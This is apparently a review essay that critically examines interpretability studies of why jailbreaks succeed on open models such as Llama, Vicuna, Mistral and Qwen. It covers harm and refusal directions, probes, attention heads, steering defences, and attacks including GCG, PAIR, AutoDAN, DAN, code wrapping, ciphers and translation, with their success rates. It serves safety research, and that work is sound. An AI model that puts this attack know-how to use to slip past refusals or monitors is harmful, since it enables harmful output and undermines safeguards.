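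To extract a concept, they pair harmful prompts with benign ones at random and record the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer. They subtract the benign state from the harmful one in each pair and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds the single direction that best summarises the rows. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i, it is the unit vector v that maximises

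(d₁ · v)² + (d₂ · v)² + … + (d_N · v)²

The result is usually close to a difference of means. The two harmful toy requests were (4, 5) and (6, 3), and the two harmless ones were (0, 2) and (2, 0). Pairing them in that order gives a difference of (4, 3) both times, so v is (0.8, 0.6), the same direction as before. Pairing them the other way gives (2, 5) and (6, 1), and v is roughly (0.84, 0.55), so the random pairing makes little difference in this example.

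This gives the ordinary toxic concept. Zhang and colleagues extract a second toxic concept from jailbreak and benign prompts, and the jailbreak concept from jailbreak and plain harmful ones. To interpret a concept, they multiply its vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into word scores, and list the words with the highest scores. These are some of the results for layer 24 of Mistral-7B:

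| Prompts | Words for the toxic concept | Words for the jailbreak concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | caution, warning, disclaimer | (none extracted) |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | caution, warning, disclaimer | CHANT, Subject |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | caution, warning, disclaimer | yes, sure |
| Automatically refined template (AutoDAN) | character, persona, caution | character, protagon, persona |
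| Template plus suffix (SAA) | sure, sorry, assured | sure, mystery |
| Prompts shared online | understood, received, hell | understood, Hello, received |
| Base64 | decode, base, unfortunately | decode, interpretation, received |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from lists like these that the models recognise the same harmful meaning in jailbreak prompts as in plain harmful ones, and they base their argument that the jailbreak concept overrides the toxic one on this. The rows for GCG and PAIR fit this account well, at least for the toxic concept. But a list of words describes the direction of a vector, not how strongly a prompt activates it. The toxic concept could lose most of its strength under attack and still decode to "caution" and "warning". The override argument depends on the toxic concept staying strong, because a weakened harm signal might explain the compliance without a jailbreak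 concept.

### Is the toxic concept the ordinary harm signal?

Another problem with extracting the toxic concept afresh from jailbreak prompts is that singular value decomposition returns a direction no matter what feature the prompts share. Suppose that an attack erased the harm signal completely, and that a third number in each hidden state recorded a fictional framing. The jailbreak prompts might then all be at (1, 1, 9) and the benign ones at (1, 1, 0). The difference is (0, 0, 9), so v is (0, 0, 1). The procedure would label this direction a toxic concept, although it reflects only the framing.

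Something like this seems to have happened in practice. For AutoDAN, the toxic and jailbreak concepts in Mistral-7B both decode to "character" and "persona", which describe the template rather than the harm. For SAA, the top word of the toxic concept is "sure". Zhang and colleagues list the top words for all 45 combinations of model and attack, and only 24 of the lists include a word that expresses warning or refusal.

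A fairer test computes the toxic vector from plain prompts and then checks whether jailbreak prompts still align with it. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that does this. It subtracts the average benign hidden state from a new prompt's hidden state and takes the cosine between the result and the toxic vector. It flags a jailbreak only if this cosine and a similar one for the jailbreak concept both pass their thresholds. Its average accuracy was 0.95, so most jailbreak prompts must still shift the hidden state in the toxic direction.

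However, the cosine ignores length. In the toy example, the average benign state is (1, 1), and a harmful request at (5, 4) differs from it by (4, 3), which has a cosine of 1 with the toxic vector. If a jailbreak shrank that difference to (0.4, 0.3), the cosine would still be 1, even though the signal had lost nine-tenths of its strength. A high cosine is evidence that the jailbreak didn't reverse the signal, but the jailbreak may still have greatly weakened it. The accuracy figures for Vicuna have the same limitation.

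It is also unclear whether the toxic vector represents harm. Zhang and colleagues read every concept at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. The toxic concept from plain harmful requests decodes to "Sorry" and "cannot" in Llama 2 7B, and to "Sorry" in Vicuna-7B. One would expect these words from the refusal direction, which mostly encodes the output of refusal words, as Zhao explained on LessWrong. The lists for Mistral-7B ("caution", "warning") and Llama 3 8B ("Illegal", "legality") look more like harm. But decoding shows which words a vector makes more likely to come next, and a refusal may also include a warning or mention the law.

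The choice of prompts weakens the case further. Zhang and colleagues generated most of their jailbreak prompts from a fixed set of harmful requests and kept them whether or not the attack worked. In a random sample of 50 Zulu prompts, none got a harmful answer from Vicuna-13B, and only 14% got one from Llama 2 7B. Finding the toxic concept in prompts that the model doesn't answer harmfully is weak evidence about how successful jailbreaks work. This objection applies less to the detector, which still had an accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 on prompts from online sources that had succeeded against all five models.

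### Steering the two concepts

Zhang and colleagues also used the concepts to defend the models, which provides a causal test of the override. When their system detects a jailbreak, it subtracts the jailbreak vector from the hidden states and adds the toxic vector, scaled to the average gap between harmful and benign prompts. Together, these changes cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Subtracting the jailbreak vector alone cut it to 12%, and adding the toxic vector alone cut it to 13%.

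Subtracting the jailbreak vector does not isolate a compliance signal, because it also restores whatever harm or refusal signal the attack removed. The drop to 12% would therefore follow under any of the explanations.

The effect of adding the toxic vector alone is harder to reconcile with intact harm recognition. If the jailbreaks had left the harm signal at its usual level, restoring it should have changed little. But the defence adds the full difference between harmful and benign prompts to whatever signal remains, which would raise an intact signal to about twice its usual height above the benign level. An increase that large might cause a refusal by itself. To settle this, an experimenter would have to measure how much of the signal each prompt had lost and add back only that amount.

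Which half of the defence mattered more also depended on the model. On Vicuna-13B, SAA succeeded 58% of the time when the defence left out the subtraction of the jailbreak vector, and 0% when it left out the toxic vector. On Mistral-7B, SAA succeeded 6% of the time without the subtraction and 52% without the toxic vector. If SAA worked by the same mechanism in every model, the same half of the defence should have mattered more in both.

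### A control with harmless content

The most informative experiment in *JBShield* is a control that tests for false alarms. Zhang and colleagues replaced the malicious content in 850 AutoDAN prompts with benign content but kept the template. If the toxic reading measures the harm in the request, these prompts should not trigger it.

Harmless prompts placed in the AutoDAN template triggered a "toxic" reading 692 times out of 850 in Mistral-7B and 686 times in Vicuna-13B. The template alone is evidently enough to produce this reading in these two models, so the same reading on a real AutoDAN attack is no evidence that the model has recognised the harmful request inside. The template rarely had this effect in the other three models, where harmless prompts triggered the reading 79 times in Vicuna-7B, 57 times in Llama 3 8B and 23 times in Llama 2 7B. The detector identified ordinary AutoDAN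 attacks on all five models with an accuracy of at least 0.97.

The evidence is clearest for Vicuna-7B, because AutoDAN succeeded against it 96% of the time. Nearly all the harmful prompts passed the toxic threshold, compared with fewer than one in ten of the harmless ones, yet the model answered the harmful ones. Some signal that depended on the harm in the request therefore survived a successful jailbreak. The toxic concept in Vicuna-7B decodes to "Sorry", so what survived at the last token may have been part of the refusal signal rather than the harm signal. Even then, the model must have represented the harm somewhere to distinguish the two sets of prompts. That would still favour refusal suppression in the broad sense, with a compliance signal outweighing what was left of the refusal signal.

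## What is the evidence that jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless to the model?

*Representation Engineering* covered two attacks on one model, so other jailbreaks might still change how a model represents harm. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested that possibility on seven models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, using 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak. The jailbreaks included personas, rules about the style of the answer, requests split into fragments, questions placed among harmless writing tasks, and optimised suffixes. Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 14B and MosaicML's MPT 7B were fairly easy to jailbreak, while the three Llama models resisted most of the attacks.

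To measure harmfulness, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one while changing as few words as possible. For example, a question about building a bomb became one about building a house. Their harmfulness vector is the average difference between the hidden states of the two requests in each pair, taken at the last instruction token in a middle layer of the model. The paired requests share their sentence structure, so the vector is less likely to reflect phrasing than the contrast between AdvBench and ShareGPT prompts in *Representation Engineering* is. It may still reflect alarming words, because ChatGPT replaced those.

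They then took the cosine between this vector and the hidden state at each token around the end of the instruction. In Vicuna 13B, the cosine rose steeply towards the end of a plain harmful request. In successful jailbreaks, it ended lower on average for every type of attack. The other models showed similar drops, although those in MPT 7B were much smaller.

### Reduction and reversal

Whether such a drop is a reduction or a reversal is easiest to see on a scale set by plain requests:

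position = (score − harmless average) / (harmful average − harmless average)

On this scale, harmless requests average 0, harmful ones average 1, and the boundary is 0.5. A jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's score to 0.6 weakens the harm signal but leaves the request on the harmful side, while one that lowers it to 0.3 moves the request to the harmless side.

Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks only with plain harmful requests, so their data provide the harmful average (1 on this scale) but not the harmless average (0). In the 2024 version of the paper, which covers only Vicuna 13B, plain harmful requests have an average cosine of 0.55. Suppose a jailbreak lowers this to 0.25. If harmless requests average −0.1, the boundary halfway between the harmful and harmless averages is 0.225, and the jailbreak has only reduced the signal. If they average 0.1, the boundary is 0.325, and the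 jailbreak has reversed the signal. The measurements are therefore evidence that jailbreaks reduce the signal, but they cannot establish that jailbreaks reverse it without the harmless average.

The reduction itself needs checking, because the cosine can fall while the score along the harmfulness direction stays the same. Suppose again that the toy hidden states have a third number, which records the framing of the prompt. The plain harmful request at (6, 3, 0) scores 6.6 along the harmfulness direction and has a cosine of 0.98 with it. A persona that moved the request to (6, 3, 9) would leave the score at 6.6 but lower the cosine to 0.59, because the vector would be longer. Jailbreak prompts often add a lot of content to a request, so some of the measured drop could arise this way.

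The paper's jailbreak vectors help to rule out the possibility that the drops are an artefact of using the cosine. Ball and colleagues computed a vector for each type of attack by averaging the differences in hidden state between jailbreak prompts and the plain versions of the same requests. If an attack changed only the framing, its vector would be at right angles to the harmfulness vector. In three of the four easily jailbroken models, the vectors had moderately high negative cosines with the harmfulness vector, which can happen only if the harm score itself fell. MPT 7B was the exception, so its small drops may be an artefact.

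### Do larger drops go with more successful attacks?

Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much an attack lowers the harm signal and how often it succeeds, although one might expect the two to be related if jailbreaks work by lowering that signal. The two attacks that lowered it most place the harmful question among harmless writing tasks. On Vicuna 13B, one of these succeeded 79% of the time and the other 33%, while a persona attack that lowered the signal less succeeded 97% of the time. On Qwen1.5 14B, another persona attack lowered the signal comparatively little and succeeded 96% of the time.

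Part of the explanation may be that the reading is taken at the last instruction token. Both writing-task attacks end with a harmless task, so, as with an adversarial suffix, that token isn't part of the harmful question and the harm signal may not reach it. Ball and colleagues do not raise this point, but it would explain why these two attacks top the list regardless of their success rate.

Ball and colleagues' 2024 version also measured attacks that mostly failed. Two of them disguise the spelling of the request, one by dropping vowels and the other by swapping letters for symbols. Both gave negative cosines with the harmfulness vector, yet they succeeded less than a fifth of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model often failed to understand the text. If so, it could not have recognised the harm or given a useful answer. Because the attack success rate counts both muddled answers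 and refusals as failures, the refusal rate would be a better test of whether a low harm signal prevents refusals.

Two attacks were also exceptions in the other direction. They ask for the answer as an encyclopedia article or as JSON (a data format), and in some examples they left the harm signal clearly higher than other successful attacks did. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the harm but not have learned to refuse in that format, or that its training to follow instructions may outweigh its training to refuse. Either would be refusal suppression in the broad sense. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks work through more than one process.

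Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same attack would be more informative than comparing different attacks, because the framing would stay the same. The averages in the 2026 version cover only successful attempts, so they cannot show whether the harm signal was higher when an attack failed.

### Removing harmfulness from the jailbreak vectors

Steering provides more direct evidence. Ball and colleagues subtracted a jailbreak vector from the model's hidden states while it ran on jailbreaks that had succeeded. This usually brought the refusal back, even when the vector came from a different type of attack. Conversely, adding a jailbreak vector produced harmful answers in 27% to 93% of test cases on the four easily jailbroken models, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

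Ball and colleagues tested how much of a jailbreak vector's effect depends on harmfulness by removing the harmfulness direction from the vector, using the same formula as for ablation, and repeating the experiment with the residual. In the toy example, the jailbreak that reversed the harm signal moved the request from (6, 3) to (2, 2), so the jailbreak vector is (−4, −1). Its component along the harmfulness direction is −3.8, which leaves a residual of (−0.96, 1.28). Subtracting the whole jailbreak vector returns the request to (6, 3) and restores its original harm score of 6.6. Subtracting only the residual moves the request to (2.96, 0.72) and leaves the harm score at 2.8, where the jailbreak had put it. If the model refuses again after the first subtraction but not the second, the refusal depended on restoring the harm score.

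The table shows the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still succeeded under each kind of steering. The last column gives the share of the jailbreak vector's advantage over the random vector that was lost when the harmfulness direction was removed, calculated as (residual − full) / (random − full).

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Residual, without harmfulness | Random vector | Share of advantage lost |
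|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.28 | 47.95 | 66.15 | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.44 | 39.74 | 56.54 | 69% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.11 | 29.58 | 61.25 | 48% |
| MPT 7B | 4.53 | 6.57 | 71.43 | 3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00 | 58.31 | 80.29 | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.50 | 18.75 | 85.29 | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.07 | 35.37 | 57.22 | 49% |

(For the residual in Llama 3 8B, the paper's summary table repeats the 35.37 of Llama 3.2 3B. The value of 18.75 is the average of the paper's detailed results for that model, 37.5 and 0.)

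The random control matters because noise alone stopped a third of the jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B, sometimes by wrecking the output. For one type of attack, the model produced only a line break. Measured against that control, harmfulness accounts for most of the jailbreak vectors' effect in both Vicuna models and Llama 2 13B, and about half in Qwen1.5 14B and Llama 3.2 3B. However, results vary widely between attacks, with a standard deviation of almost 30 points around the 47.95% average. The Llama figures also come from only 37 to 50 jailbreaks per model.

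In MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness vector made almost no difference. Jailbreaks may work differently in this model, or the vector may have missed the model's harm signal. A single example output from MPT 7B weakly supports the second explanation. When Ball and colleagues added the vector to harmless questions, the other three easily jailbroken models refused to answer, but MPT 7B declined to take sides on a question about peaceful protest and then answered it anyway. If adding the vector barely causes refusals, removing it probably wouldn't have much effect either.

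Some of the vectors still worked without their harm component, even in Vicuna 13B. The residual from the attack that forbids the usual refusal phrases cut the average success rate to 20%, and one from an attack with rules about punctuation and word length cut it to 10%. With the residuals from a well-known persona attack and one of the writing-task attacks, the rate was 60% and 68%, about the same as with the random vector. Attacks that restrict the wording of the answer seem to involve something besides a lower harm signal, perhaps a direct effect on refusal words. Removing the harmfulness direction also barely reduced the similarity between the vectors of different attacks, so they must have much else in common.

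Ball and colleagues conclude that harmfulness suppression is a central mechanism in almost all of the models but not the only one. They note that a single direction may not capture all of a model's representation of harm. If it doesn't, the residual still contains part of that representation, and the test underestimates how much the representation matters. They also didn't test whether restoring only the harm component, by the amount the jailbreak had removed, is enough to bring refusal back.

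### Does the harmfulness vector measure harm or refusal?

Adding the vector to harmless questions makes most of the models refuse, which Ball and colleagues treat as a check that the vector is meaningful. But adding the refusal direction has the same effect. If their vector partly measures refusal, refusal suppression could explain both a lower score under attack and the loss of effect when they removed the vector.

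They describe taking their readings at the last instruction token, the position that tracked harmfulness for Zhao and colleagues. This objection therefore has less force than it did against *JBShield*, which read the last token of the whole prompt. It still has some force because the 2024 version treats the tokens that open the assistant's turn as the end of the instruction, although they are post-instruction tokens, and the 2026 version is less explicit about where the instruction ends.

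One of the 2024 examples suggests that the harmfulness vector partly measures refusal. The attacker tells the model to give an ordinary answer first and an unrestricted one after it. The cosine similarity with the vector rose while the model wrote its refusal, then fell when the harmful answer began. If the vector measured only harm, the similarity should not have fallen as the text became more harmful.

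In the 2026 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues anticipated that their harmfulness vector might partly represent refusal. They built a second vector by averaging over all the tokens of the instruction, so that the final tokens would count for less. Jailbreaks also lowered the similarity to this vector, but by less than for the first vector in every model except MPT 7B. The drop may be smaller because the first vector partly represented refusal, but averaging over many neutral words could also have weakened the harm signal.

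The two research groups disagree about some jailbreaks even at the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues found that belief scores stayed high for some of their jailbreak prompts. That finding is compatible with a reduction on average, because the average over successful attacks can fall while many individual prompts keep most of their harm signal.

### Seven attacks, layer by layer

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used classifiers with a fixed boundary, so they could look for reversal, which Ball and colleagues could not. The paper develops work that He and colleagues first released as *JailbreakLens*, and covers seven attacks on five models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B.

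He and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4 turn each into a similar harmless one, for example by changing stealing personal information to protecting it. They trained probes on 70% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. At every layer, they built three probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. One was a linear classifier, one compared the state's distances to the harmful and harmless averages, and one used principal component analysis. In Llama 2 7B, all three were close to 99% accurate from about the tenth layer onward.

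When He and colleagues applied the probes to jailbreak prompts, the probes classified most attacks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. They take this as a sign that all the attacks work mainly by deceiving the model's perception of harm. But the probes have not yet reached their full accuracy in those layers, so a "safe" reading there may only mean that the model has not yet identified what the prompt asks for.

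The attacks differed in the later layers, which are more informative. In Llama 2 7B, three attacks looked safe through all the layers: DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction; ReNeLLM, which rewrites it and embeds it in a task such as filling in a table; and CodeChameleon, which encrypts it inside a programming task. AutoDAN and PAIR looked safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones. He et al. acknowledge that some successful attacks stay close to the harmful cluster, which is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that jailbreaks succeed by making malicious inputs look safe.

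They also decoded the hidden states of Llama 2 7B into words at each layer. Plain harmful requests produced words of refusal, and harmless ones produced "Sure". DeepInception and ReNeLLM prompts produced words related to the task and no words of refusal. An example with a GCG suffix produced both "Sure" and "Sorry", with "Sure" well ahead in the last few layers. An example from PAIR produced words of refusal up to the last layer.

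### The refusal head and the affirmation head

To find the components behind these shifts, He and colleagues scored each attention head by its direct contribution to the model's next word:

refusal score = contribution to "Sorry" − contribution to "Sure"

In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 (the refusal head) contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 (the affirmation head) contributed most to accepting harmless ones. The same two heads contributed most in Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama. The table gives their activity in Llama 2 7B under each attack. A value of 1 means the refusal head is as active as it is on plain harmful requests, or the affirmation head is as active as it is on harmless ones.

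| Prompt | Probe reading in late layers | Refusal head | Affirmation head | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Harmful | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0% |
| Plain harmless request | Safe | −0.08 | 1.00 | – |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | Safe | 0.10 | 1.00 | 36% |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten, inside another task) | Safe | 0.38 | 1.00 | 41% |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted, in code) | Safe | 0.48 | 1.00 | 37% |
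| GPTFuzzer (evolved templates) | Near the boundary | 0.28 | 0.07 | 26% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | Harmful | 0.76 | 0.02 | 23% |
| PAIR (rewording by another model) | Harmful | 1.00 | 0.98 | 30% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | Moves towards harmful | 1.00 | 0.98 | 24% |

He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the affirmation signal. But their own results show GCG and PAIR leaving the refusal head at 0.9997 of its usual activity. (The paper's text also gives 0.9997 for DeepInception, but this is a misprint for the 0.0997 in its table.) On Vicuna 7B, ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and GPTFuzzer also leave the refusal head at full strength.

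For GCG and PAIR in Llama 2 7B, the heads behave as expected if a compliance signal outweighs an intact refusal signal. The paper does not make clear whether its averages include failed attempts, but including them could hardly hide a large drop. If the refusal head fell to 0.5 in the 24% of GCG attempts that succeeded and stayed at 1 in the rest, the average would be 0.88.

The refusal head carries only part of the refusal signal, though. Under GCG, the multilayer perceptron in layer 22, which He and colleagues also found important, pushed less towards refusal even though the refusal head did not. He and colleagues did not test whether switching off or amplifying the heads changed the model's answers, which Deng and colleagues did test for their safety and continuation heads. The scores are less meaningful in some models than in others. In Vicuna 7B, the word that stands for affirmation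 is "Title" instead of "Sure", and in Llama 3 8B the refusal head already scores 0.56 on harmless requests.

### Are the probes reading harm or "Sorry"?

The heads measure refusal and compliance, so the evidence that these attacks make requests look harmless to the model depends on the probes. He et al. checked what the probes had learned by decoding their directions into words. For two of the three probes, the safe direction gave words such as "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful direction gave "cannot" and "Sorry". The linear probe gave mostly fragments, with "Yes" on one side and "not" on the other. He et al. take these words as confirmation that the directions represent safety, but directions that represented refusal would produce the same words.

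The position of the reading also suggests that the probes may track refusal rather than harmfulness, since the last token of a chat prompt is normally a post-instruction token. The probes often classified AutoDAN prompts as harmful, and in the paper's worked example Llama 2 7B opened with a refusal before answering. They classified DeepInception prompts as safe, and in that attack's example the model answered directly. A probe that predicted only whether the next words would be a refusal would give both results. In the table, the attacks classified as safe also weakened the refusal head. PAIR activated the affirmation head almost fully but did not weaken the refusal head, and its prompts were still classified as harmful.

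*JailbreakScope* also reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between how safe the probe rated a jailbreak prompt and how far the prompt shifted the two heads. These measurements are not fully independent. He and colleagues chose the words for scoring the heads by decoding the probes' directions, so both measurements partly follow the same contrast between "Sure" and "Sorry". They also caution that an accurate probe is not causal evidence.

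The format of the prompts may also affect the probes' results. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* warns that directions of this kind can rely on superficial features of wording or structure, so accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt is often misleading. The probes in *JailbreakScope* were trained on short, plain requests. The three attacks that looked safe throughout are the ones with nested stories, tables and code, which resemble the training prompts least.

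Suppose a coding template lowers every request's score by 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1. A harmful request falls from 1 to 0.4, which counts as a reversal. But a harmless request in the same template falls from 0 to −0.6, so the gap between them is still 1 and the model still distinguishes the two. If the template had erased the harm signal, both requests would have the same score. Putting harmless requests through the same seven attacks would show which of these happens, much as Zhang and colleagues did with the AutoDAN template.

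## Does the answer depend on the kind of attack?

The studies that found harm recognition intact and those that found it lowered mostly tested different attacks, on different models and with different measurements. Any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. Chua and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by applying one pair of directions to three very different attacks in the same model.

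### Persona, rewording and code in one model

They extracted the harmfulness direction at t_inst and the refusal direction at t_post-inst, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. They then projected the hidden states of jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B onto both directions at layer 27, where the two are nearly orthogonal. Plain harmful requests scored high on both directions, and harmless ones scored low.

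| Attack | What it does | Harmfulness score | Refusal score | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona that ignores its rules | High | Low | Refusal suppression |
| PAIR | Has another model reword the request until the target answers | Negative | High | Neither |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in a code-completion task | Near that of harmless prompts | Near that of harmless prompts | Harm recognition suppression |

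Every row uses the same model, directions and layer, so these cannot explain why the rows differ. The pattern also holds at layers other than 27. In Llama, DAN prompts scored as harmful from layers 12 to 28, while CodeAttack prompts stayed near zero on the harmfulness direction throughout the network.

In Qwen2.5-7B, CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts, but the persona attack DAN had moderate to high scores on both axes. Because the refusal signal was still present, a compliance signal explains DAN's result better than weakened refusal does. DAN may therefore work somewhat differently in the two models.

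The high harm score for DAN needs a control that Chua and colleagues do not report. Persona prompts often mention breaking rules, which could raise the score whatever the user then asks. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues put harmless content into the AutoDAN template and still got "toxic" readings for most prompts in two of their five models. Testing harmless questions inside the DAN persona would show how much of the score comes from the persona.

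*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that attack templates work by suppressing refusal. It reports that templates suppress one group of attention heads, while features that mark the request as harmful persist in another group. Intervening on only eight of the suppressed heads raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 0% to over 95%. Disrupting a few heads is evidently enough to make this model comply, even if the rest of its safety representation remains intact.

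### Why PAIR fits neither explanation

Harm recognition suppression and a weakened refusal signal both predict a low refusal score, but PAIR's is high. A compliance signal could explain why the model answers anyway, but it would not explain the negative harm score. (One of the paper's own summaries, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, does not fit PAIR either.)

The harm score is the more doubtful of the two. PAIR's score was negative in nearly all layers of Llama, most strongly in layers 0 to 4 and from layer 28 on. In the first few layers, a token's representation contains little information from the rest of the prompt, so a strong score there is unlikely to reflect what the request means and could easily reflect wording or punctuation. AdvBench and UltraChat differ in style as well as in harmfulness, and a direction built from their difference will include both. Chua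 and colleagues attribute the negative score to rewrites that resemble educational or safety-conscious text. They conclude that the model represents these prompts as less harmful than ordinary harmless ones, but a direction that partly measures style would give the same result.

The paper is also inconsistent about PAIR in Qwen2.5-7B. Its main analysis reports moderate to high scores for both harm and refusal under PAIR, but its layer-by-layer analysis says PAIR makes the harm score negative in both Qwen and Llama. If the main analysis is right, PAIR seems to work in Qwen through a compliance signal that outweighs the harm and refusal signals combined, and the puzzle applies only to Llama.

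The probes used by He and colleagues classified PAIR prompts as harmful in the late layers of Llama 2 7B, which seems to contradict the Llama result. But those probes may have been tracking refusal, and PAIR also left the refusal head fully active. If so, both studies show that PAIR leaves the refusal signal in place, and they seem to conflict only because one measured harm and the other measured refusal.

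Some separate evidence suggests that information about harm survives rewording. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of writing strictly from left to right. A linear classifier trained on the models' representations of harmful and benign prompts detected PAIR rewrites well, though it did not catch every kind of attack. A trained classifier can give most weight to the features that best separate the two groups, while a difference of means includes every feature on which their averages differ. The classifier may therefore find harm in rewrites that a difference of means misses. Diffusion models may also represent prompts differently from Llama, so the result makes Chua and colleagues' negative score less convincing but does not refute it.

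The best current description of PAIR is that the refusal signal survives and something else outweighs it. Whether harm recognition also survives remains open.

### Requests in code or cipher

Harm recognition suppression predicts CodeAttack's low scores, but we would also expect them if the model had not yet worked out what the prompt asks for. The request never appears as an ordinary sentence, and t_inst comes at the end of the program, where the model may be representing a coding exercise.

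*DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, describes a case that fits this second possibility. The undefended model treated the prompt as a routine code-completion task, and the hidden objective emerged only in the program it wrote. The defence has no access to hidden states, so the case shows only how the model behaved. Still, if a model pieces the request together as it writes, there might be no harm signal at the end of the prompt for an attack to weaken.

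Chua and colleagues' results for larger models are consistent with a role for decoding. They had a judge grade each answer from 1 to 5, then rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. CodeAttack's score rose from 0.350 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.688 on the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 0.417 on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.632 on the 72-billion-parameter version. Of the four attacks they graded, only CodeAttack became more effective with size in both families. PAIR's score rose in Llama but fell in Qwen, and the score for nested fiction fell in both. Larger models are probably better at reconstructing a request from code, which would help an attack that depends on it.

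Models sometimes cannot reconstruct a request written in a cipher. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64. The two larger Qwen2.5 models could decode Base64, but only about a fifth of the Base64 requests produced answers above a modest threshold of harmfulness.

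Some models write that they have decoded a message when they have not. According to *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Mistral 7B answered a Base64 request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to one about attacking a database. The paper labels these answers comprehension failures. A test that counts every non-refusal as a success would record them as jailbreaks, and a harm probe would correctly find little harm in the model's hidden states.

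To give a harmful answer, the model has to decode the request at some point, and the timing determines which explanation applies. If it decodes the request while reading, it could recognise the harm and still fail to refuse, which would be refusal suppression in the broad sense. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) counts it as a separate safety failure when a model decrypts a harmful instruction without flagging it. If the model decodes the request only while writing, a probe at t_inst will find no sign that the model recognises the harm, even though nothing has been suppressed. "Harm recognition suppression" is then a misleading name, but a monitor that reads only the prompt will still miss the attack.

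These possibilities are hard to tell apart using only harmful encoded prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that researchers usually test encoded prompts with harmful content and check for excessive refusal with ordinary text, so they rarely test harmless encoded prompts. In its experiments, the models behaved almost alike on harmful encoded prompts, so those prompts revealed little about how the models differed. The paper's argument is about behaviour, but it applies equally to hidden states, because a low harm score for an encoded request means little without the score for a harmless request in the same encoding.

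### Translated requests

Researchers have made this comparison most thoroughly for attacks that disguise a request by translating it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped the languages by their share of a large web archive. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Russian, but only 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili and Khmer. Qwen's refusal rate fell the most, from 85.6% to 28.8%. The models had not stopped refusing altogether in the low-resource languages, where they still refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, of which they refused 9.8%.

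A translation, like a coding template, can lower the scores of all requests alike, but it can also narrow the gap between harmful and harmless ones. If H and B are the average scores of harmful and harmless (benign) requests, the total change is

H(translated) − H(plain) = [B(translated) − B(plain)] + [gap(translated) − gap(plain)]

where the gap is H − B. Suppose that plain requests average 1 and 0, and translated ones 0.5 and −0.3. The harmful average has dropped by 0.5, but 0.3 of that is a shift shared by all requests, and the gap has shrunk only from 1 to 0.8. The model still distinguishes the two kinds of request, although a boundary fixed at 0.5 would miss many of the harmful ones.

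Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages in their study and applied it to the others. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, and well above chance in all of them. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't change if every request's score shifts by the same amount. Harmful requests did score lower on average in the low-resource languages. Adding the direction to the hidden states restored many refusals, but it had to be added more strongly in those languages than in the high-resource ones.

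The title therefore draws too sharp a contrast between action and representation. The harm signal remains, which favours refusal suppression. But it is lower, and raising it restores many refusals, as harm recognition suppression predicts. The abstract claims more carefully that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

Aziz and colleagues also read the final token of the prompt and chose the layer at which removing the direction most reduced refusal. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction similarly, so the signal that survives translation may be partly a weakened refusal signal. But the scores still separate harmful from harmless requests, so the model must still represent the difference.

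One result suggests that calibration is a large part of the problem. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on the high-resource languages, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, and used it to decide whether to add or remove the direction. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was then 54.5 percentage points, compared with about 34 without any intervention.

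*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) gives a different account, in which models do not clearly separate harmful from harmless requests in many languages. The paper describes its analysis as downstream of harm recognition because it examines the layer where refusal arises. A model could therefore separate the requests poorly at that layer even if it had recognised the harm earlier.

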